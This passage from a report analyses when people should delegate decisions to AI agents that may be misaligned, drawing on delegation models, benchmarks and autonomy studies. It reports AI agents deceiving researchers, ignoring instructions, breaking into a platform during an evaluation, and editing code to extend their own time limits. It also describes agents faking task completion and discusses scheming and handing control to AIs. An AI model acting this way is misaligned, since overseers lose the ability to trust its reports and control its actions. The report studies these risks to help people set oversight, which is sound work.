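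She has two controls. She can fix the share of each group that the AI treats and let it choose which patients. She can also restrict its data so that no patient's chance of benefiting, given what the AI knows, falls outside limits she sets.

The first version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025), shows why the fixed share is useful. In its example, the AI reports how a patient attribute relates to the need for treatment, and the designer uses the report to decide whom to treat. Suppose the 40% of patients who have the attribute are exactly those who benefit from treatment. A misaligned AI can claim that nobody with the attribute benefits and that two-thirds of the others do. This fits the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie, and she treats the 60% of patients who don't benefit. If she had fixed the treated share at 40%, the AI could have caused at most 40% of patients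 to be treated without benefit.

Fixing the share limits the harm but doesn't improve the ratio of her potential gain to her potential loss. With unrestricted data, she risks losing one point to a misaligned AI for every point she could gain from an aligned one. Restricting the data changes that ratio.

In the paper's example, 400 of 900 patients, or 4/9, benefit from treatment. The designer gives a weight of η = 5/8 to the worst case and 3/8 to the best. If she lets the AI use any data and treat 400 patients, she gets 400 in the best case and −400 in the worst, for a weighted score of −100. No other treated share gives her a positive score. Suppose she instead restricts the data so that the AI can't identify any patient with less than a 1/3 chance of benefiting, and lets it treat 150. An aligned AI still finds 150 patients who benefit. A misaligned one has to treat at least 50 who benefit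 along with 100 who don't, so the worst case is only −50. Her weighted score is (3/8) × 150 − (5/8) × 50 = 25, which Fudenberg and Liang prove is the best she can do.

The restriction applies in only one direction. When most patients in a group don't benefit from treatment, she should let the AI recognise those who clearly do, but may need to keep it from recognising those who clearly don't. When most patients benefit, the advice is reversed, because the default is to treat everyone and the AI is used to find the exceptions.

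#### Which groups to delegate first

Fudenberg and Liang prove that a designer should first delegate the groups whose share of beneficiaries is closest to one half, where treating everyone and treating nobody are about equally good. These come before the groups where she is already fairly sure what to do, even though starting with those might seem more cautious. The table applies their formula to the three age groups in their example.

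| Age group | Share who benefit | Most she can gain per point risked | Delegate if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 75+ | 1/10 | 1.25 | 0.56 |

With η = 5/8, she delegates the two younger groups and decides for the oldest herself.

The third column shows the reason for this order. The strictest useful restriction prevents the AI from finding any patient whose chance of benefiting is below the group's average. In the youngest group, a misaligned AI would then have to treat patients with a 4/9 chance of benefiting, and she would lose 1/9 of a point on each. In the oldest group, the chance would be 1/10 and she would lose 0.8 of a point on each. An aligned AI gains her up to 1 point per treated patient in either group, so she can gain up to 9 points for each point at risk in the youngest group, but only 1.25 in the oldest.

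The dividing line of one half assumes that harm and benefit count equally. If an unneeded treatment did three times as much harm as a successful one did good, a patient would need a 75% chance of benefiting to justify treatment, and the order of the groups could change.

To use this method, the designer must be sure that the data can't reveal any patient with less than a 1/3 chance, even though she doesn't know how the data relate to benefit. Fudenberg and Liang assume she can choose these limits, and leave open how to derive them from real patient records. They also leave open the case of a partly aligned AI.

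### Averages or worst cases?

Fudenberg and Liang's weight η expresses how much the designer cares about the worst case, in which the agent is misaligned and the facts about the patients are as unfavourable as possible. It is not the probability of misalignment. In their April 2026 draft, they trace this weighted rule to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951 and credit Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) with formalising the stricter rule of choosing the option with the best worst case.

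Under the weighted rule, the traveller facing a yes-or-no choice should delegate when η < G/(G + L). This is the same formula as before, with a weight in place of a probability. A passed test lowers the probability, but the weight stays the same unless she decides to change it. If she puts all the weight on the worst case, she should never delegate to an agent that might be misaligned.

The best reason to prefer expected values is that a strict worst-case rule treats a one-in-a-billion chance of misalignment the same as a 50% chance, so no test can change the decision. The rule would also rule out most human help. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people sensibly rely on financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. Someone who makes many separate decisions by expected value will usually gain overall, provided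 her probabilities are about right.

The argument for worst-case rules is that both conditions may fail for AI agents. Nobody has a long record of agents known to be misaligned from which to calculate a probability, so one careful person might estimate 0.1% and another 3%, on either side of the traveller's threshold. A strategic agent can also influence the evidence behind these estimates.

Decisions to delegate may also be linked. Suppose 1,000 travellers each use an agent with a 0.5% chance of misalignment, and together they expect to gain 500 points. If the agents are independent, about five will be misaligned, and the group will lose points overall only a little more than 1% of the time. If the agents are all copies of one system, the group has a 99.5% chance of gaining 1,000 points and a 0.5% chance of losing 99,000. The expected gain is the same, but gains from aligned agents can no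 longer offset losses from misaligned ones.

A defender of expected values can reply that if losing 99,000 points at once is more than 1,000 times as bad as losing 99, then L was set too low. Raising L would account for the size of the loss but wouldn't provide a reliable probability.

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) combine the two approaches. Their adviser tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. The principal picks the rule with the highest expected payoff, assuming the worst about what the adviser says when it isn't bound to the truth. They prove that she should believe reports within a range and treat more extreme ones as if they were at its edge. If the range ran from 20% to 80%, she would treat a report of 99% as 80%.

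They also derive how likely alignment must be for advice to be worth having. In a simple example made up for this report, 40% of patients benefit from a treatment, the adviser knows which ones, and the payoffs are the same as before. Following its advice earns 0.4 per patient if it is truthful and loses at most 0.6 if it isn't. Advice is therefore useful only if the chance of misalignment is below 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. This is the original threshold with L set to the worst possible loss.

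If the principal is unsure how likely misalignment is, she can apply the worst-case rule to the range she finds plausible. A traveller who puts the chance of misalignment between 0.1% and 3% would not delegate, because 3% is above her threshold. If the agent then passes the test that only 5% of misaligned agents pass, the top of her range falls to about 0.15% and she can delegate. Under this rule, unlike the strict one, evidence can change her decision. But she also has to use the highest pass rate she finds plausible for misaligned agents. If she can't rule out that they always recognise the test and pass it, the top of her range stays at 3%.

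## Do the toy thresholds carry over to real AI agents?

The traveller could work out when to trust her booking agent because the examples made simplifying assumptions. The agent's misalignment was a single fixed number, a mistake on one trip did not affect the next, her own skill stayed the same, and she knew what kinds of trip would come up. Real agents and supervisors break all of these assumptions, though this does not always make delegation worse.

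### One fixed number for misalignment

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. It was meant to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. The company has dropped the plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its assigned tasks.

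Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on this point. OpenAI built a test modelled on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority in this test, even without its usual safeguards, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. A customer who had found GPT-6 Astra safe enough for some task and gave the next version the same permissions could have made a serious mistake. A score of zero also doesn't prove that an agent will always stay within its authority. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, zero violations would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

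Without GPT-6.1 Astra, customers would still have been offered GPT-6 Astra rather than having to do everything themselves. The new model's added usefulness over GPT-6 Astra therefore had to justify its added risk, which is a much harder test than beating an unaided human. Most of the toy models leave out this comparison between two agents, which companies face at every upgrade.

Misalignment can also depend on the situation. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test by the company Sakana AI of a system that automates scientific research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Anyone who gave it only short experiments would have seen no sign of this. A constant bias can't describe such an agent, because its behaviour departs from what the user wants only when a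 restriction gets in its way. Capped delegation also assumes that the agent can't move the cap, so a time limit in code that the agent can edit is not a reliable cap.

### Mistakes that build up

In most of the toy models, each decision doesn't depend on earlier ones, but a real agent that works on the same document for a week starts each day with the changes it made the day before.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage accumulates this way. The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and descriptions of crystals, and wrote pairs of editing tasks that undo each other. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file ordered by date. A perfect editor would end up with the original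 ledger, so the researchers could score the result without preparing a correct answer. They ran ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, each starting from the previous result.

Each field has its own scoring. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams does.

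All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half of the content on average. The best three lost about a quarter. The table gives the percentage of content that survived for five of the models. The last column is this reference's own calculation of what would survive if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Forecast from the first 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
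| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

The forecast is too pessimistic for all five models, but by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 looked equally good after two edits but ended 16 points apart, so a short trial would not have shown which one to choose. The damage continued past 20 edits, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60% in runs of 100.

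Although the average curves are smooth, a model typically reproduces the document almost perfectly for several rounds and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and find that these failures account for about 80% of the total loss. Claude 4.6 Opus had one during the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. If failures occurred independently at that rate, 77% of runs would have had at least one by the end (again, this reference's own arithmetic), but only 49.7% did.

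The most likely explanation is that some documents and edits are much riskier than others, so failures are concentrated in the same runs. A principal who can recognise the risky ones can delegate the rest, but knowing only the average failure rate isn't enough to do this.

She can also undo an edit if she keeps a backup and notices the damage. Weaker models mostly delete content, which a reader may spot from the length alone, while the strongest mostly keep the content but introduce errors into it. If a reviewer caught half of the critical failures and restored the previous version each time, the loss would fall by roughly 40%, from about 25% to 15% for the best models, assuming the unaffected rounds go on as before.

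Four models lost an average of 6 points more when they could use tools to run code and edit files, although the researchers used a basic set-up and expect that a better one might do more. Losses were also greater for longer documents. GPT 5.4 kept 91% of a document of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 60% of one ten times as long. Removing irrelevant files reduced the loss slightly at first and by 2 to 8 points at the end.

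These figures aren't delegation thresholds, because they compare the models with a perfect editor rather than a person who makes mistakes. Few people would have a document restructured 20 times without looking at it. The models also date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been fast. GPT 5.4 kept 72% of the content, while GPT 4o, which is 16 months older, kept only 15%. The exact percentages will go out of date much sooner than the finding that short trials can be misleading.

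### Tasks outside the tested set

The box game showed that a principal can't assume that a safe range for one set of boxes applies to another. The document experiment gives a practical example. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Python programming was the only field in which most models passed (17 of 19), and the best model passed in only 11 of the 52 fields. A programmer who has delegated coding to an agent for months without trouble therefore has little evidence about whether it can handle her accounts.

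Even within one field, a user who gives an agent a goal doesn't know exactly which decisions she is handing over. Passi and Singh distinguish delegating an *action* from delegating *discretion*, which includes the choice of how to do the task. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do routine analyses in a way that scientists would accept. Some agents appeared to finish a task but turned out to have taken a shortcut or used misaligned data or a faulty reference. The toy models specify the options in advance, whereas these agents come up with many of the options themselves, and the principal may learn about an option only after the agent has taken it.

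### Supervisors change too

Simulated humans usually make errors at a fixed rate, but a real person's attention depends on what she is supervising. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice. Their evidence is fieldwork, so they don't measure how much attention drops.

The earlier review example, with the same invented point values, shows how much this could matter. When 5% of proposals are bad and the reviewer catches 60% of them, she averages 0.26 points per proposal. Suppose an upgrade lowers the share of bad proposals to 3%, and she catches only 30% of them because she now sees so few. Her average then falls slightly, to 0.25, even though the agent has improved.

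If she had stayed as alert as before, she would average 0.43, and if she stopped reviewing, she would average 0.37. Reviewing is better than not reviewing only if she still catches about half of the bad proposals. To check this, an organisation would have to occasionally add known bad proposals to her queue and count how many she stops.

Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before it is too late. A pause button provides only part of this, and is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Without the other conditions, they warn, the supervisor mainly serves to take the blame. The off-switch game builds in all four conditions, since the human knows the value of the action, and the robot announces the action and waits for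 her answer.

A supervisor's skill may also fade if she stops doing the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives this as a reason to choose a lower level of autonomy even for a task the agent could do alone, as when a language learner practises instead of asking for a full translation. In the squared-error model, fading skill raises V_H, the variance of the human's own errors, and so raises the bias she should accept. Delegation would then look more and more justified only because she had delegated before. The formula is correct for each day taken separately, but it leaves out how delegating today affects her ability to do the task later.

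### Experiments with adjustable autonomy

In the gridworlds of Fuchs and colleagues, a manager chose which player should act at each step, but both players were programs. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested a similar idea with real people. Each of the 50 participants worked with a simulated robot in a computer-game office, where they sorted books, labelled and filed documents, threw away rubbish and answered the door for new deliveries. A shelved book or a completed folder earned 5 points, and a piece of rubbish earned 1. Some steps needed both partners, since only the human could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels.

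With no autonomy, the robot only followed commands. When a problem came up, the low-autonomy robot asked what to do, the moderate-autonomy robot suggested something and waited, and the high-autonomy robot acted and told the human. A fifth version switched between these levels. If it was confident which colour of label the human needed, it brought the label; otherwise it asked. The researchers wrote these rules after a pilot study in which a robot annoyed people by confidently bringing the wrong colour. The human could overrule the robot in every version.

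Ten people worked with each version, for three rounds of eight minutes.

| Robot's autonomy | Average score | Standard deviation | Commands from the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 35 | 30 |
| Low | 197 | 31 | 31 |
| Moderate | 203 | 31 | 19 |
| High | 211 | 37 | 16 |
| Adjusted to the situation | 220 | 36 | 17.5 |

The paper's summary reports that teams did best with the adjustable robot. It had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. It led the high-autonomy robot by 9 points, which is worth less than two books and is about a quarter of a standard deviation. It led the low-autonomy robot by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. By the two-standard-error rule, and counting each participant once, an experiment would need roughly 130 people per version to have even odds of detecting a 9-point gap.

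Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adjustable robots than with the other three, and people gave significantly fewer commands to robots with moderate autonomy or more. The scores hardly differed, so the main benefit of autonomy in this game may have been that it saved the human's attention. The game's score doesn't measure that benefit, but it would matter to a principal who values her time.

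*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy* also gave the human and the robot the same goal, so it can't show how much misalignment people should tolerate. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) comes closer to varying how well their goals align. Its 182 participants checked encyclopedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot. One only helped with corrections, and another also added sources unasked. A third helped but also simplified the text unasked, against the user's goal, and a fourth didn't help with the errors at all. Each participant used all four, so differences between people matter less than in the office game. But the study was meant to validate questionnaires about how cooperative an AI seems, and a pleasant chatbot that quietly rewrites an article could score well on them even if it did badly by the principal's own standards.

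*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions in which teams worked on data-analysis problems. Adding collaborators could lower performance if nothing coordinated them. Performance improved, most clearly in teams of three, when the team had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. The researchers introduced the memory and the approvals together, so the approvals may account for only part of the improvement. Another limitation is that the human participants were simulated.

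### How people set autonomy in practice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice separate from what the agent is able to do, as the toy models do. It defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and illustrates them with one agent that has a fixed model and fixed tools and gets the same research request at every level. A user who is a collaborator, for instance, can edit the agent's plan herself, while a consultant can only ask for changes.

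An agent's autonomy level doesn't measure how much harm it could do. In the essay's example, an agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may stop to ask at every turn. In the terms used here, the first has high autonomy and little reach. The essay proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" that describe how an agent behaves. An agent's tools matter as much as its level, so a certificate would have to cover both.

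Designers often set an agent's level of autonomy just by instructing it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) tests this in a simulated supply chain, with different instructions for each of the five levels. The fourth, for example, tells the agent to consult the user only about obstacles it can't resolve alone. The researchers change one stage of the chain at a time, keep the others at the middle level, and run each setting twelve times to see how costs and the share of orders filled respond. This is an easy way to draw the curves needed to set a threshold. But an instruction limits an agent only if the agent follows it, and failing to follow instructions was one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. When the stakes are high, it is much safer to have the software around the agent enforce the limit.

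Software teams can also set autonomy by type of task. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes an example team that lets an agent install routine updates to third-party code without approval, because automated tests and a security scanner check the result. For ordinary features, the agent works alone but must ask about anything ambiguous, and a human reviews the evidence at the end. Any change to the login system needs a human-approved plan and a review of each step. The team writes these rules down and revisits them after some months in light of what went wrong.

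Much of the 2026 guidance for companies that deploy agents recommends the same approach, called *graduated autonomy*, in which people approve risky and irreversible actions and relax the approval requirements as performance data accumulate. This is sensible for frequent, low-stakes tasks, where mistakes show up quickly. But a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters, so three months without a problem may justify autonomy for routine updates but not for the login system.

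The record also has to come from the same kind of work. Success on short edits is weak evidence of success on long ones, and a new model version starts with no record of its own. An agent that performed well under review may have done so partly because someone corrected its mistakes or because it behaved differently when watched. A cautious company would therefore relax approval for one type of task at a time and keep checking a random sample afterwards.

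### Should an AI ever have full autonomy?

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues against full autonomy, by which it means something narrower than delegation. The paper distinguishes AI that pursues objectives people have set, AI that also adapts to changes in its environment, and AI that develops its own objectives. Only the third kind counts as fully autonomous, and only when it lacks responsible human oversight. A booking agent that buys flights without asking would therefore be allowed.

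In the toy models, the agent's goal is drawn once and never changes, but Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced AI models modified the goals they had been given. They also disagree with the toy models about the size of the loss, since one of their arguments is a threat to humanity's existence. In the formula π < G/(G + L), the tolerable probability of misalignment approaches zero as the loss L grows without limit. Adewumi and colleagues reject any expiry date for the ban because some of their arguments would not weaken with time.

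One of those arguments is that AI systems trained on human data pick up long-standing human failings such as prejudice and deceit. Human overseers have these failings too, so the argument supports oversight only if people catch failings in a machine that they don't notice in themselves, or if the human and the AI fail in different places. Likewise, a second player in a gridworld is useful only if the two players fail in different places. Passi and Singh's work also suggests that providing responsible oversight is much harder than requiring it.

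The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The post argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. In the squared-error model, this is a claim that V_H is enormous.

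Bentham's Bulldog also objects that the toy models measure every outcome by what the principal wants, so any departure from her wishes counts as a loss. He wants AIs that reflect on moral questions and may reach conclusions that people today would reject. If those conclusions are right, part of what a toy model counts as the agent's bias is actually the principal's. But she would struggle to tell such an agent from a misaligned one, since both would do things she objects to and might explain them well.

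The answer depends heavily on how outcomes are valued, as the post's own guesses show. In those guesses, a future without a handoff is worth less than a tenth as much as a good moral compromise, which is itself worth less than a tenth as much as the best future. If the best future is worth 100, keeping control is worth less than 1. If a successful handoff achieves the best future and a failed one is worth 0, the formula would favour handing over control even with a 99% chance of misalignment (this reference's own arithmetic).

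Before a handoff, Bentham's Bulldog asks for strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals, for stable preferences that still respond to good reasons, and for a record of good decisions in low-stakes settings such as running a company. This caution makes sense if a failed handoff could be far worse than 0, or if people can wait and hand over later. The simple formula treats the choice as now or never, so it assigns no value to waiting.

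*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, calls deferring in a rush hugely risky and strongly favours buying more time, but accepts that waiting may be impossible. It considers a situation in which AI progress is so fast that people can't keep up, and developers let AIs do nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. The alternative to delegation is then a human who falls further behind each month, rather than one with constant skill.

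Redwood Research would defer only to AIs that are not scheming against their developers and that do good work on messy problems where nobody can check the answer. Experimenters have no reliable score for such work, so they can't measure a threshold in the simplest way. Redwood would also limit deference to AIs slightly more capable than the minimum for the job, because it expects more capable ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme. This matches the case in Bergemann and colleagues' model where bias rises with capability. Unlike Bentham's Bulldog, Redwood wants the AIs to remain correctable and people to keep the long-run decisions about values.

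Redwood Research's main hope is that AIs which start out good enough will make their successors better. This depends on whether bias shrinks or grows from one generation to the next, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the squared-error model with an uninformed human principal, an agent with a bias of 0.2 is below the delegation threshold of 0.289. If each agent builds a successor with half its own bias, the second successor has a bias of 0.05 and the first agent's bias hardly matters. If each successor is instead a quarter more biased than its predecessor, the second has a bias of 0.31, and the principal should take the decision back but may no longer be able to. She can't distinguish these cases by testing only the first agent's bias, because it is the same in both.

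The post also considers letting developers trust AIs completely on some tasks while still checking or restricting them on others. It predicts that this will matter well before anyone defers to AIs on everything. For example, if AIs could be trusted with everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until later AIs were good enough to take over.
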